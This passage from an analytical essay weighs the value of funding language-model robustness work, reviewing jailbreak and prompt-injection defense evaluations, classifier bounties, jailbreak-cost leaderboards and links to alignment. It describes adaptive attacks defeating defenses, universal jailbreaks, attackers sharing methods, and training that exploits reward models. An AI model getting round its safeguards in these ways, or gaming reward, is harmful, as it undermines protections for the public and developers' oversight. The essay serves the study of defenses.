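Later that year, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material that an AI system reads. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. They had usually tested their defenses against a fixed list of old attacks, or against a general-purpose algorithm with little computing power.

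Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 defenses, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. One defense failed 2% of the time under the kind of test its designers used, but 96% of the time under the adapted attacks. The most resistant of the four filters they tested failed 71% of the time. The team also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, an automated search for attacks succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded in every case.

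Researchers had already made this mistake with image classifiers, and repeating it strengthens the case that the field wastes much of its effort. The two critical papers are not fully independent, though, because Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr worked on both.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and said they wanted to learn whether each defense worked, not how hard it was to break. By this standard, a defense that fails after a week of expert work is as broken as one that fails in a minute, though the difference may matter a great deal to a company. The team still thought filters were worth having because they stop some unskilled attackers.

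### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented attempt to make attacks harder is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic writes a list of the kinds of content it allows, such as recipes for mustard, and the kinds it forbids, such as recipes for mustard gas. A language model uses this list to generate many examples of both kinds, and Anthropic trains two filters on them. One checks what the user writes, and the other checks the answer.

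Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and took too much computing power to be practical.

A revised version was much cheaper, adding 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It refused an additional 0.38% of real users' requests, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. However, the 3,000 hours of testing were done on the earlier, more restrictive version, so they aren't direct evidence about the revised one.

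The filters did worse in a public demonstration in February 2025. They held for five days against 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours in total over the week. In the last two days, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier than a real attack in some ways, since participants got automatic feedback on their answers and Anthropic didn't update the filters. But the total hours exaggerate how long a skilled attacker needs, because most of them were spent by people who failed.

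*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version. Its filters read each answer together with the question, which makes disguised answers easier to recognize. The first filter checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a better filter. It adds little computation because it uses the main model's internal activity, which the computer has to calculate anyway.

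The new system costs a fortieth as much as the team's first design that read questions and answers together. That design cost about 50% more than the older filters, so the new system costs about 1/27 as much as those filters. If the older filters added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the new system would add less than 1%. It flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, and testers spent over 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak.

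The evidence that the newer filters are harder to break is less conclusive than the evidence that they are cheaper. The older filters had 13 serious failures in 695,000 test queries, and the first of the new designs had two in 226,000. The new failure rate is less than half the old one, but if the two systems were equally robust, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in four. Expert testers outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though only with substantial effort and automated tools.

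The low refusal rate also applies only to the subject of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude Fable 5's filters, which also covered cybersecurity, triggered in up to 5% of sessions. Even so, three years earlier few skeptics would have expected a filter to withstand this much testing while refusing so few requests.

### The price of a jailbreak

Outside testers have seen a similar improvement. The UK's AI Security Institute needed about ten minutes of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Davies and his team at the institute still broke every frontier system they tested.

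FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, has tried to express this difficulty in dollars. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, assembled 67 jailbreak components, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks. An experienced tester chose 500 more combinations. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as biological weapons or hacking. These are the July 2026 results for the four companies' newest models:

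| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. Newer models were not always safer. The expert-chosen attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four areas.

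The tests left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues say these can be particularly effective against the most robust models, so the zeros in the table are weak evidence that a model would withstand a determined attacker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The security company Penligent traces the UK institute's discovery of such jailbreaks to a document OpenAI published on July 9, a few days before FAR.AI tested the model.

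The previous model, GPT-5.5, also withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks. Yet Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute had found a jailbreak for it that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. According to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, this took six hours of expert work, and a configuration problem kept the institute from checking OpenAI's fix. If the experts' time was worth $200 an hour, the jailbreak cost $1,200. That is less than a tenth of the $14,000 in the table, which suggests that the price of a random search can greatly overstate the price of a skilled one. (OpenAI may have fixed the weakness before FAR.AI's tests.)

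More recent models still sometimes fail. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* describes a public competition in late November 2026 in which 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant of 24 models, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% against the least resistant. On Gray Swan's own test of biological misuse, a single attempt had a 2.9% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. At 2.9%, an attacker would need about 34 attempts on average. These figures measure individual successes, not how long it would take to find a universal jailbreak.

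Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another public index on December 1. It measures whether models' refusals withstand common attack techniques and whether the models still answer harmless questions. Like FAR.AI's tests, it is better at identifying weak safeguards than at proving that strong ones will last.

### Is the problem intractable?

Progress may be slow because the problem is impossible to solve. If solving it means building a model that no input can fool, this explanation fits the record of both image classifiers and language models well.

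The argument from slow progress is weaker if a solution means making attacks take more time and effort. The time an attack took rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months, while the CIFAR-10 record rose by less than ten percentage points between October 2020 and June 2024. FAR.AI's publications also reach different conclusions depending on the standard. In 2023 its researchers estimated only a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before AI transformed society. In 2026 *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* called security "a choice, not a limit of technology," because other companies already used defenses against every weakness it had found. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns preventing catastrophic attacks altogether and the second concerns stopping well-known attacks.

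### Did researchers choose the wrong target?

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) blame slow progress on the field's goals. They think researchers tried too hard to improve benchmark scores and paid too little attention to whether the tests were sound. Some tests of language models, for instance, combine copyright violations and dangerous instructions in one score. A model may then look easy to attack because its developer never trained it to avoid quoting books. Schwinn and colleagues recommend testing one type of harm at a time, on open models that anyone can study.

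This would make results easier to trust, but it may not make progress faster. Image classification already had a simple objective, public models and a standard test, and progress still leveled off. The clearest recent gains came from companies working on a practical problem with no formal definition of harm.

Academic researchers who tried to perfect a single model may have chosen the hardest part of the system to improve, and the whole system around the model may have been a better target. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that without its outside safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as recent predecessors. On a test of severe biological requests, it gave acceptable answers 94.3% of the time, slightly below GPT-5.5's 95.8%. OpenAI's new protection came largely from systems that monitor the model's internal activity and its answers.

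The same document contains evidence that models themselves can improve. On one prompt injection test, the score rose from 42.3% for GPT-5.1 to 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the test used known attacks, which Nasr and colleagues consider a poor guide to what an adaptive attacker could do.

### Was raising attackers' costs the achievable goal?

Safe makers rate a safe by how many minutes it resists a skilled person with good tools. By that measure, the best protected language models have improved considerably. The industry is also starting to grade jailbreaks by severity. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, describes a rating system from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, with criteria similar to those Anthropic proposed after the Fable 5 episode.

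A jailbreak can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4, which normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly. Its score fell to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Zhu and colleagues' work suggests that this loss shrinks as models become more capable, so defenders should not rely on it.

The comparison with safes fails when attackers share their discoveries. If an expert spends seven hours finding a jailbreak and gives it to 1,000 people, that is about 25 seconds of work per person. Making jailbreaks harder to find therefore helps much more when companies also find and fix them quickly. DeepSeek apparently did not do this, since a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to *Security Stress Test* (2026). Organized groups can also pass on methods.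 Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

High costs also deter some attackers more than others. A price of $14,000 might stop a lone amateur, but not a government or a large criminal organization. The comparison is weaker still for helper systems, because discouragement and lack of money don't limit a training process that exploits a reward model as they might limit a criminal. The process can make millions of attempts as part of ordinary training.

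Of the explanations so far, this one fits the evidence on deployed language models best. It implies that robustness research can be a good investment even if no system ever becomes unbreakable, but mainly as a defense against attackers with limited skill and money.

### A warning about alignment

Slow progress may also be a sign that alignment will be just as difficult. Adversarial robustness for images was a small, well-defined problem, and researchers could measure it quickly. Human values are much harder to define, and a failure may not be obvious. Rando and colleagues make a similar argument about security, that people who can't solve carefully limited problems are unlikely to solve broader ones.

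How much slow progress on robustness should change someone's view of alignment depends on how similar the two problems are. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that alignment is as hard as robustness, and would expect slow progress on robustness with 90% probability if it is and 60% if it isn't. After seeing slow progress, she should raise her estimate to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. The change is modest because in robustness, opponents study each defense and then respond, a difficulty that alignment may not share. If alignment depends on graders that a training process can exploit, the two problems are more alike and slow progress on robustness is a stronger warning.

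The warning weakens one common reason for leaving robustness research. In the formula VT / R, a low T favors other work only if T is higher elsewhere. If alignment is just as hard, moving a researcher from robustness to alignment makes sense only if alignment is more neglected or more important. But the warning doesn't show that robustness deserves more money. A funder who takes it seriously might prefer methods that tolerate exploitable models, or try to slow the deployment of powerful systems until somebody makes progress.

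### Does company spending make extra funding redundant?

Companies now spend heavily on safeguards. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a standard AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost over $1 million, excluding staff and outside testers. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of repeated improvement. A charity that paid for another search like OpenAI's would probably add little.

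Under the logarithmic formula, theLIKELY effect of extra money depends on how much a project already receives. Suppose companies spend $100 million a year on their own safeguards, while independent testing gets $2 million. An extra $1 million increases the first budget by 1% and the second by 50%. If both kinds of work are equally tractable and valuable, the money achieves about 41 times as much in independent testing (log 1.5 divided by log 1.01). The budgets are invented, but other things equal, extra money achieves much more in the less-funded work whenever the funding gap is large.

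Company spending is also very uneven. *Security Stress Test* found that low-skill attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that everyone's security depends heavily on the least robust frontier models, because an attacker whom Claude refuses can try another model. Raising the cost of breaking Claude from $14,000 to $140,000 would not help much if Grok gave the same assistance for $58. It would help more if Claude were much more capable, because the attacker would then lose capability by switching.

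FAR.AI's results suggest that the weaker companies need to adopt known methods more than they need new ones. Funders could pay for public comparisons, common standards and better ways to report jailbreaks, none of which requires a scientific breakthrough. This partly supports the skeptics, because some of the most useful spending on robustness wouldn't go to robustness research.

Companies also have weak incentives to do certain kinds of research. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers rate the severity of the jailbreaks people report to them and benefit from understating it. Filters on a company's servers don't protect open-weight models. A company that sells a chatbot has good reason to stop jailbreaks that could cause a scandal, but less reason to study whether its graders would withstand a much more capable model it hasn't built yet. As Greenblatt argued, commercial pressure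 encourages companies to fix reward hacking that makes their products worse. They have less incentive to look for failures that customers wouldn't notice.

Industry spending therefore makes some safety funding redundant, especially money to improve filters at the best-protected companies. It is a much weaker argument against funding independent adaptive testing or research on robust helpers. O'Gara's suggestion that robustness make up no more than 5% or 10% of safety-focused work seems reasonable for a portfolio of that kind, though nobody has measured the returns well enough to defend an exact share.

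The investment argument depends on whether further work keeps making successful attacks harder, even for experts who adapt to the defense. We can't tell by comparing the seven hours from the UK institute's earlier tests with the six hours for GPT-5.5, because they come from different models and perhaps different subjects. To find out, testers would have to attack each new flagship model under the same rules, with similar skills and tools, and publish how long they needed. If the time rose from hours to weeks, the skeptics would have underestimated how tractable the problem is. If it stayed near a single working day despite growing budgets, they would have a good case for spending additional money elsewhere.
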